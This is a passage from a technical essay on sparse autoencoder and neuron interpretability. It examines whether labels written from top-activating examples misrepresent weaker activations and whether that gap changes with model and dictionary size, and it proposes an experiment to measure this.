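Both methods remove the target concept almost completely. This is nearly guaranteed, because the range covers about 99% of a neuron's activations on text about the target, so the two methods do almost the same thing there. On other text, more activations fall outside the range, and the range-only method leaves them in place. Those activations evidently help the model, because removing them too does much more damage. Even the range-only method reduces the model's accuracy on other concepts by about half or more, so the ranges for different concepts must overlap considerably.

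The researchers repeated the test on SAE features, using the encyclopedia categories. With an SAE of about 16,000 features, removing all the activations of 81 features per concept raised perplexity on general text by 9.5, while removing only those in the concept's range raised it by 1.0. With about 65,000 features, the increases were 6.2 and 0.3. Activations outside the range therefore accounted for roughly 90% or more of the increase.

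This is good evidence against treating a feature as one concept plus unimportant noise. However, Haider and colleagues set the ranges by concept rather than by strength, so activations outside a range can be stronger or weaker than those inside it. The experiment shows that a unit's activations can matter for more than one purpose, but not how much of the effect comes from weak activations.

Their examples also give a reason not to rely on the top of a range. One neuron in the Llama model responds mainly to science and technology news. The clearest examples are near the average activation for that topic, where the articles are about microprocessors. Near the upper end of the range, the articles mix technology with business, as in one on Wi-Fi subscription plans. Near the lower end, they include sport and world news.

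### Effects that are clearer than their causes

A feature whose activating passages seem to have nothing in common is not always noise. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in Gemma 2 9b whose label, written from activating passages, had a detection score of only 0.6. But when they activated the feature artificially, the model produced words to do with reputation.

They call this an output feature, a feature whose effect on the model's text is easy to describe. It activates on passages where a word about reputation is likely to come next. These passages may have little else in common, and a reader would have to predict the next word about as well as the model does to recognise them.

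To score labels for such features, the researchers let the model write text with and without the intervention. They then ask how much more likely a second language model finds the label *z* after reading the altered text:

$$S = \mathbb{E}\big[\log p(z \mid \text{altered text}) - \log p(z \mid \text{normal text})\big]$$

A strong enough intervention could make the model repeat one word forever, which would be very easy to label. The comparison therefore includes only interventions that change the model's predictions by the same average amount.

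At layer 32 of Gemma's 42 layers, intervention scores had a slight negative correlation with fuzzing scores, so features that were harder to explain from their inputs tended to be slightly easier to explain from their effects. However, the fuzzing scores used labels written from activating passages, while the intervention scores used labels written from the effects of interventions. Layer 32 is also late in the network, where we might expect many features to be closely tied to the next word. Intervention scores were higher for the trained SAE than for a randomly initialised one, so the method seems to detect something that training produced.

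A poor input label is therefore weak evidence that an activation is meaningless. But intervention scoring doesn't show what a naturally weak activation does, because the researchers choose how strongly to activate the feature. A weak activation could push the model towards the same words about reputation, but less strongly, or its effect could be too small to change any word the model writes.

### When the most influential features are hard to explain

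Researchers interested in influence might rank features by how much removing each one worsens the model's predictions, then concentrate on explaining those at the top. Delisle and Tan tested the labels of the 100 top-ranked features in each model, along with 100 random features. The table gives average scores with random negatives, where 0.5 is chance. The last two columns are for SAEs trained after removing the single direction that dominates the model's activity.

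| Model | Most damaging | Random | Most damaging, direction removed | Random, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.47 | 0.75 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.57 | 0.72 | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.55 | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.57 | 0.81 | 0.76 | 0.80 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.52 | 0.79 | 0.72 | 0.82 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.81 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.80 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 0.81 |
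| Gemma-2-9B | 0.76 | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

In the first five models, the labels for the most damaging features are little better than chance, and for GPT-2 they are slightly worse than chance. The size of the gap depends partly on which language models do the labelling and scoring. For these scores, Qwen wrote the labels and Mistral tested them. When the two swapped roles, the gap shrank from 28 points to 5 for GPT-2 and from 16 to 8 for Pythia-160M.

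Much of the damage turns out to be an artefact of the SAE. Language models produce enormous activations on a few tokens, and these can put up to 99.9% of the variation in a layer's activity along one direction, *v*. An SAE could represent this with one feature that points along *v*. But it can do equally well with two features that lean away from *v* on opposite sides, along another direction *u*, so that their sideways parts cancel:

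$$a\,v = \frac{a}{2\cos\theta}\Big[(\cos\theta\, v + \sin\theta\, u) + (\cos\theta\, v - \sin\theta\, u)\Big]$$

Suppose *a* is 100 and each feature leans 80 degrees away from *v*. Each must then have an activation of about 288. Removing both features leaves an error of 100, but removing only one leaves an error of about 288, because nothing cancels the remaining feature's sideways part. A feature removed alone therefore looks extremely important, even though the model may not use the direction *u*.

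The experiments support this account. In GPT-2, Pythia-160M, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen, removing only the sideways part of each feature did 88% to 100% as much damage as removing the whole feature. About 47 of GPT-2's 50 most damaging features had no match in an SAE trained from a different random start, compared with about 27 of 50 random features.

These features seem important largely because of how the SAE happened to divide up one direction. This is a serious problem for the defence of top examples, because by the usual argument these features should be interpreted first, since they have large activations and removing them does great harm. Even after the researchers removed that direction, the features whose removal did the most damage were no easier to explain than random ones in any of the eight models.

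Delisle and Tan also tried to make each model switch between "is" and "are" by copying the activations of five features from a sentence with a different subject. When they chose the five from the 50 most damaging features, the success rate was 0% in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen. After they excluded features aligned with the dominant direction, it rose to 9%, 32% and 4%, respectively. In Gemma-2-2B, whose ranking had far fewer of these artefacts, the success rate stayed at about 65%.

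The measured importance of a feature also depends on what replaces its activation. When the researchers replaced GPT-2's activations with other positive values from the same feature, 83% of the 50 most important features recurred in other training runs, compared with about 5% when they used zero. The choice of replacement matters in any comparison of strong and weak activations, because setting a strong activation to zero changes it much more than setting a weak one to zero.

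### Steering, monitoring and explaining a computation

How much weak activations should count depends on what a researcher wants to do with the feature. They may hardly matter for steering a model towards a concept. Templeton and colleagues set the Golden Gate Bridge feature to ten times its maximum activation, and the model began to describe itself as the bridge. At that strength, the feature's weak responses to other landmarks are irrelevant, and the best test of the label is whether it predicts the change in the output. Steering by removing a feature is different, because setting it to zero everywhere also removes its weak activations.

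Monitoring for a rare event depends on how well activations indicate that the event is present, whether or not those activations affect the output. The next table shows what would happen if a monitor raised an alarm whenever the invented feature's activation passed a threshold.

| Threshold, as a share of the maximum | Alarms per million tokens | Alarms that fit the label | Label-fitting activations caught |
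|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 39% | 100% |
| 25% | 300 | 71% | 55% |
| 50% | 100 | 92% | 24% |
| 75% | 25 | 98% | 6% |

With the highest threshold, nearly every alarm is correct, but the monitor misses 94% of the activations that fit the label. It also misses events on which the feature doesn't fire. If the event is dangerous enough, a developer might prefer the lowest threshold and pay for people or another model to filter out the false alarms. A label's score on top examples doesn't help with this choice, because it describes only the last row.

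To explain a whole computation, researchers would ideally weight each activation by its effect on the output. The recall of a label would then be

$$R_{\text{effect}} = \frac{\sum_x |f(x)\, d\cdot g(x)|\; m(x)}{\sum_x |f(x)\, d\cdot g(x)|}$$

where *m(x)* is 1 if the label fits and 0 otherwise. If the output is equally sensitive to the feature everywhere, this is the same as weighting by activation strength, which gives 56% for the invented feature. If weak activations have as much effect as strong ones, the result is 39%, and if the effect grows with the square of the activation, it is 74%. Even that is well below the 98% from top examples.

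Weak activations of different features can also combine on a single token. Ten features that each add 0.3 to a token's score have the same effect as one that adds 3, and an explanation that leaves out all ten omits that effect. Some of the computation may not appear in the features. When Bricken and colleagues replaced their small model's layer with the SAE's reconstruction, they kept 79% of the layer's contribution to prediction. Perfect labels for every activation of those features would still leave the other 21% unexplained.

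## Whether larger models have more broadly active features

Nearly all the language models in the experiments so far have fewer than ten billion parameters. The main exception is Claude 3 Sonnet, whose size Anthropic has not published. If top examples become more misleading as models grow, results from small models will overstate how trustworthy labels for the largest ones are. Top examples could become more misleading because a larger model represents more concepts, including rarer and more abstract ones. But a larger model also has more room to give each concept its own unit, which could make them less misleading.

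### Density, breadth and misleading top examples

"Broadly active" could mean that a feature fires often (density) or that it fires in many kinds of context (breadth). A feature that fires on every "the" and nothing else is dense but narrow. The code-error feature that Templeton and colleagues found is broader. It fires on misspelled variable names in Python, C and Scheme, on division by zero and on invalid input to a function, though not on typos in English prose. It probably still fires rarely, since most text contains no broken code.

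Neither density nor breadth makes top examples misleading by itself. The label "errors in code" is short and could fit the code-error feature at every level of activation. Top examples mislead when they are less varied than the feature's other examples. We can measure this as the gap between a label's recall on the strongest activations and its recall on all of them:

$$G = m_{\text{top}} - \sum_b p_b\, m_b$$

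Here *p_b* is the share of the feature's activations in band *b*, and *m_b* is the share of those that the label fits. For the invented feature from earlier, the gap is 98% minus 39%, or 59 points.

Suppose a feature fires equally often on ten topics. If the topic has no effect on how strongly it fires, the 20 strongest passages are like a random sample and will cover about nine of the ten topics on average, so an explainer that reads them will see most of what the feature responds to. But if one topic always produces the strongest activations, all 20 passages will be about that topic, even though the feature's density and breadth are the same, and a label that names only that topic will miss 90% of the feature's activations.

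### Average density depends on the autoencoder

Two properties of an SAE determine the average density of its features, so comparing that average between an SAE trained on a small model and one trained on a large model doesn't show whether the larger model has more broadly active features.

Suppose a researcher runs *T* tokens through a model and records which of the SAE's *N* live features (those that ever fire) are active on each token. If feature *i* has density *dᵢ*, it is active on *dᵢT* tokens. If an average of *L* features are active per token, the total number of activations is *LT*. Adding up the activations feature by feature must give the same total, so

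$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i T = L\,T \quad\Rightarrow\quad \bar d = \frac{L}{N}$$

The mean density is the average number of active features per token divided by the number of live features. Templeton and colleagues trained three SAEs on the same layer of Claude 3 Sonnet, each averaging fewer than 300 active features per token. They counted a feature as dead if it never fired in a sample of ten million tokens. Dividing 300 by the number of live features gives an upper bound on each SAE's mean density.

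| Features in the SAE | Share dead | Live features | Highest possible mean density |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | 2% | 1.0 million | 2.9 in 10,000 |
| 4.2 million | 35% | 2.7 million | 1.1 in 10,000 |
| 33.6 million | 65% | 12 million | 0.25 in 10,000 |

The ceiling falls almost twelvefold even though the language model is the same. Exact counts for the SAEs that Paulo and colleagues used show the same effect. At layer 20 of Gemma 2 9b, their SAE with about 16,000 features had 36 active per token, and the one with about 131,000 had 34. Averaged over all features, including any dead ones, a feature was active on 0.22% of tokens in the smaller SAE and 0.026% in the larger one.

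With a TopK SAE, the researcher directly sets the number of features active on each token. If 50 of 16,384 features are active on every token and none are dead, the mean density is 0.31% for a language model of any size.

The spread of densities around the mean can still depend on the language model. Suppose an SAE has 1,000 features and an average of ten are active per token, so the mean density is 1%. Every feature could have a density of 1%, or five features could be active on every token while the other 995 have an average density of about 0.5%.

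### What the densest features do

Dense features, which are active on a large share of tokens, seem an obvious place to look for hidden breadth. Sun and Stolfo (2025), in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs*, argue that many of them reflect something real in the language model, though some researchers have suspected that they are just a by-product of training. When Sun and Stolfo removed the directions of the dense features from the model's activations and trained new SAEs on what was left, fewer dense features appeared. If dense features were only a fault of SAE training, we would expect them to reappear.

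Many dense features come in pairs that point in nearly opposite directions. This makes sense if each pair represents a quantity that can be positive or negative, because an SAE feature can't go below zero, so the quantity needs one feature for each sign. If the quantity is positive half the time, each feature will be active on about half of all tokens.

Sun and Stolfo found dense features that track a token's position in the text, others that represent parts of speech, and others that help regulate how certain the model's next-token predictions are. Dense features relate to the structure of the text in early layers, to its meaning in middle layers, and to the model's output in the final layers.

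A dense feature can have a small gap between its two scores even when its label is wrong. For example, an explainer given only 32-token excerpts has no information about where each excerpt came from, so its label for a feature that tracks position will probably be poor for both strong and weak activations. A small gap is therefore a good sign only if the scores themselves are high.

Dense features can also have little effect on an average over features. Suppose 50 of an SAE's 16,384 features each have a density of 30%, and an average of 50 features are active per token. A random sample of 500 features will typically include only one or two of the dense ones, yet they account for 15 of the 50 activations on an average token. If larger models had more dense features, an average over activations would change a lot, even though an average over randomly chosen features might hardly change.

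Sun and Stolfo's findings are a reason to count dense features in models of different sizes, but they don't show whether larger models have more.

### Neurons in larger language models

Comparing neurons avoids the problem with SAE settings, because neurons are part of the model. Bills and colleagues found that their labelling method "works poorly for larger models". Atkinson and Feucht write that explanation scores "plummet" as the subject model grows.

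Neither OpenAI's summary of the study nor Atkinson and Feucht's notes link the fall in scores to a particular sampling rule, and its interpretation depends on the rule. If the scores came from random text, larger models might have neurons that respond to more things, or neurons that fire more rarely. If they came from top-and-random text, then even the strong activations became harder to predict, and top examples would reveal the difficulty rather than hide it. A fall under only one rule does not show how scores under the two rules differ.

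Bills and colleagues suggest that the fall may be due to later layers, which are harder to explain. Larger models usually have more layers, and this alone could lower the average. If neurons scored 0.30 in the first 12 layers of any model and 0.10 in every later layer, a 12-layer model would average 0.30 and a 48-layer model 0.15, even though neurons at the same layer would score the same in both.

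Even if depth explains the whole fall in scores for neurons, SAE features may not get harder to explain as models get deeper. Paulo and colleagues got their lowest scores in the earliest layers of Gemma 2 9b, and the scores stayed about level after the first few layers.

In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) studied the effect of model size without using written labels. They trained simple classifiers to detect more than 100 properties of text, such as being in French, from a model's neurons. They limited each classifier to between one and 256 neurons. If a single neuron is enough to detect French, the model represents French sparsely. They repeated this on seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

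On average, larger models represented the properties more sparsely, but the trend varied by property. Programming languages and facts about people needed fewer neurons in larger models, while the number needed for parts of speech and compound words changed little. For some of the simplest properties, the smallest models needed the fewest neurons.

Gurnee and colleagues think this is because larger models learn rarer properties well enough to dedicate neurons to them, and also split some broad properties into narrower ones. A small model might have one neuron for words in capital letters, while a large model might have separate, narrower neurons for abbreviations, constants in Python code and people shouting on the internet.

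This evidence is still indirect, because the number of neurons a property needs differs from the number of properties a neuron responds to. One neuron in the study detected the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score above 0.95, but titles made up less than half of its activations. The rest were on section headings, which are so rare in random text that they hardly affected the score. A neuron can therefore look dedicated to one property in this kind of test and still respond to others.

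The study also shows that reading only top examples can be misleading even in a very small model. One neuron in the second layer of the 70-million-parameter model responds to many unrelated phrases, including "prime factors". But when the researchers ran the model on ten billion tokens, 16 of the neuron's top 20 examples came from German words beginning with "Schönhe". Anyone who read only those examples would have missed nearly everything else the neuron does.

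### Neurons in larger image networks

*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) reports the largest human study of this question, which tested 767 units from nine image networks. The networks ranged in size from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million parameters, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Their training sets ranged from about one million images to 400 million.

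For each unit, crowdworkers saw nine images that activated it strongly and nine that activated it weakly. They then chose which of two new images they thought would activate the unit more. Someone guessing at random would be right half the time. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers.

When the example images were real photographs, people answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. Their accuracy was no higher for larger networks or for networks trained on more data, and it was slightly lower for ConvNeXt and another recent design than for GoogLeNet, which was almost a decade old.

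In the main test, the two new images came from the extremes of the unit's range, so the test can't detect a unit that responds to a wider variety of images at middling activations, such as one that activates strongly for dogs and moderately for cats and wolves.

Zimmermann and colleagues also used less extreme images and report that performance "breaks down dramatically" on harder tasks. This would show that the gap grows with size only if performance fell more in the larger networks. The largest network in the study is also tiny by the standards of current language models.

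### What a wider dictionary changes

Researchers often train an SAE with more features (a wider dictionary) when they study a larger model. Width itself affects the features, so it is hard to tell whether a difference in them comes from model size or dictionary width.

A wider SAE contains more specific features. Templeton and colleagues found one feature for San Francisco in their smallest SAE, two in the middle one and eleven in the largest. They also found that an SAE is more likely than not to have a feature for a concept if the concept's frequency in the training data is at least about one divided by the number of live features. An SAE with a million live features would tend to have features for concepts that occur at least about once per million tokens.

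Whether wider SAEs have better features depends on the test. Paulo and colleagues' labels for the wider of their two SAEs on Gemma 2 9b scored higher in both detection (0.74 against 0.70) and fuzzing. But *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* found that features in wider SAEs fired less reliably on new text that a language model wrote to match their examples. On Gemma 2 2B, features in SAEs with 65,000 features fired on 92% to 94% of the new passages, compared with 85% to 87% in SAEs with a million. The decline remained after the researchers adjusted for how often features fire. Average reliability also fell with width in seven SAE designs, which they tested on Gemma 2 2B and the smaller Pythia-160M.

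These results are compatible because the tests measure different things. Suppose an SAE splits San Francisco into eleven features, each firing on one-eleventh of the passages about the city. The label "San Francisco" will fit every passage that activates any of them, and it will score very well against random negatives, since few random passages mention the city. But each feature will fire on only 9% of the passages that fit the label.

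Splitting a feature into recognisable topics, such as the city's restaurants and its streets, shouldn't make it less reliable on new text, because the language model writing the text could copy the narrower topic. The fall in reliability suggests that some features in wide SAEs have boundaries that are hard to see in their examples. The size of the fall is uncertain because the researchers' filters removed 51% of features from the 65,000-feature SAEs and 79% from the million-feature ones. The new text was also based mostly on top examples, so the test gives little evidence about weak activations.

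Image models show a similar trade-off. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) matched groups of SAE features to concepts that people had marked in images. They also made pairs of images that differed in one attribute, such as the same bird with a plain or a striped belly, and checked whether the matching features switched on or off as they should. Wider SAEs matched the marked concepts better, but their features tended to respond less well to the changes. SAEs of moderate width gave the best balance.

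All these comparisons hold the subject model fixed. They show that a large model can appear to have narrower or less reliable features than a small one just because its SAE is wider.

### Reasons to expect a larger gap

The best argument that larger models hide more activity behind their top examples starts from the rarity of what they learn. Suppose a feature fires correctly on a share *p* of all tokens, because its concept is present, and fires weakly on a share *q* because of interference from other concepts. The share of its activations that fit the label is

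$$\frac{p}{p+q}$$

If *q* is one in 100,000, the label fits 91% of activations when the concept occurs once in 10,000 tokens, but only 9% when it occurs once in a million. The strongest activations could all fit the label in both cases, so both labels would get a perfect score on top examples. If larger models represent more of these rare concepts, a larger share of their features could have labels that fit the top examples but often not the weaker activations.

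Abstraction could also widen the gap, even without any noise. A small model might represent a bug in Python and a bug in C separately, while a larger one might use a single direction for both. If Python bugs happened to activate that direction most strongly, the top examples would make the feature look specific to Python. Templeton and colleagues found many features in Claude 3 Sonnet that respond to the same idea in several languages, or in both text and images. But they deliberately looked for sophisticated features, so their examples don't show how common such features are or whether one kind of input dominates their top-activating examples.

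The falling scores in Bills and colleagues' study fit both arguments, though they also fit the simpler explanation that larger models have more late layers.

### Reasons to expect no increase

Larger models also have more dimensions, which should reduce interference. Suppose *k* other concepts are active on a token, each with strength *a*, and their directions are random in a space of *n* dimensions. Each one adds a small positive or negative amount to the feature's activation. The total has an average of zero and a standard deviation of

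$$\sigma = a\sqrt{\frac{k}{n}}$$

This formula doesn't include the total number of concepts the model stores. With 50 other active concepts and 2,304 dimensions, as in Gemma 2 2B, *σ* is about 0.15*a*. If the feature activates only above 0.5*a*, interference will activate it on about 3 tokens in 10,000. Doubling the number of dimensions reduces this to less than one in a million.

This would easily outweigh even a hundredfold fall in the concept's frequency. However, the benefit disappears if the number of active concepts per token also doubles. Directions in real models also aren't random. Related concepts such as Alcatraz and the Golden Gate Bridge have similar directions, and extra dimensions won't separate them if the similarity is useful to the model.

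Label scores that cover the whole activation range also provide some evidence. In Delisle and Tan's tests with random features and random negatives, average scores rose with size across the three Pythia models, from 0.72 to 0.81, and were the same for the two Gemma 2 models. If features in larger models had much noisier weak activations, we would expect scores to fall with size.

This is the most relevant comparison so far, since it uses SAE features from models in the same family and includes weak activations. But random negatives may have been easier to rule out for the larger models, as they seem to have been when Gemma 2 9B was compared with GPT-2. More importantly, the comparison doesn't include a separate test on top examples. If scores on top examples rose faster with size than scores for the whole range, the gap between them would have grown even though both improved.

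The evidence slightly favors the view that the gap doesn't grow with model size. The main evidence for growth is an old result about neurons that has at least one other good explanation. However, none of these studies compared scores on top examples with scores on the full distribution at several model sizes, so none of them measured the gap.

### An experiment that could settle it

A direct test would use one family of models with the same training data and similar designs, such as Pythia, and keep the explainer, scorer and text fixed. Researchers would train SAEs of several widths on each model, at the same relative depth and with the same number of active features per token.

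Using several widths matters because no single choice is fair. If every model gets an SAE of the same width, the SAE will probably cover a smaller share of what the larger models represent. Even the widest SAE on Claude 3 Sonnet had features for only about 60% of London's boroughs, all of which the model could name. If width grows with the model, the effects of width and model size are mixed together. With a grid of model sizes and widths, the researchers could separate them by fitting

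$$G = \alpha + \beta \log_2 P + \gamma \log_2 N$$

where *P* is the number of parameters in the model and *N* is the number of live features. The coefficient *β* is the change in the gap when the model doubles in size and the SAE stays the same, and *γ* is the change when only the SAE doubles. If *β* were 1 point and *γ* were −1 point, a study that doubled both together would find no change and miss the effect of model size completely.

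For each feature, the explainer would write one label from strong examples and another from examples across the deciles. The scorer would test both labels on fresh top examples, fresh examples from every decile, and a common set of negatives. The second label would help explain any growth in the gap.

| Gap as the model grows | Labels written from the whole distribution | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
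| Grows | Remove most of the growth | Larger models have features that are broader than their top examples suggest |
| Grows | Leave most of the growth | Weak activations are noisier in larger models, or harder to describe |
| Stays the same or shrinks | Make little difference to the trend | Top examples are no more misleading in larger models |

Researchers should report results separately for rare and common features, because if the argument about rarity is right, the gap will grow mostly among the rare ones. This requires enough text to keep each rare feature's top examples distinct from its other examples. They should also report an average weighted by activations, so that thousands of sparse features don't obscure the results for a few dense ones.

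The experiment doesn't need a huge number of features. If the gap has a standard deviation of 25 points across features, then with 500 features per SAE, the difference in mean gap between two SAEs would have a standard error of about 1.6 points. The Pythia models that Gurnee and colleagues used span between six and seven doublings in size, so a *β* of 1 point would mean a difference of more than 6 points between the smallest and the largest. Drawing several independent sets of examples would guard against the shared shifts that van der Ben and colleagues ran into.

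Scoring would also be cheap. Five model sizes and three widths would give 15 SAEs and 7,500 features. If the scorer tested each feature's two labels on 300 passages per label, it would read 4.5 million passages. At the prices that Paulo and colleagues estimated for detection with Llama 70b, the scoring would cost about $265, and writing the 15,000 labels would cost about $3. Most of the expense would come from training the SAEs and collecting their activations.
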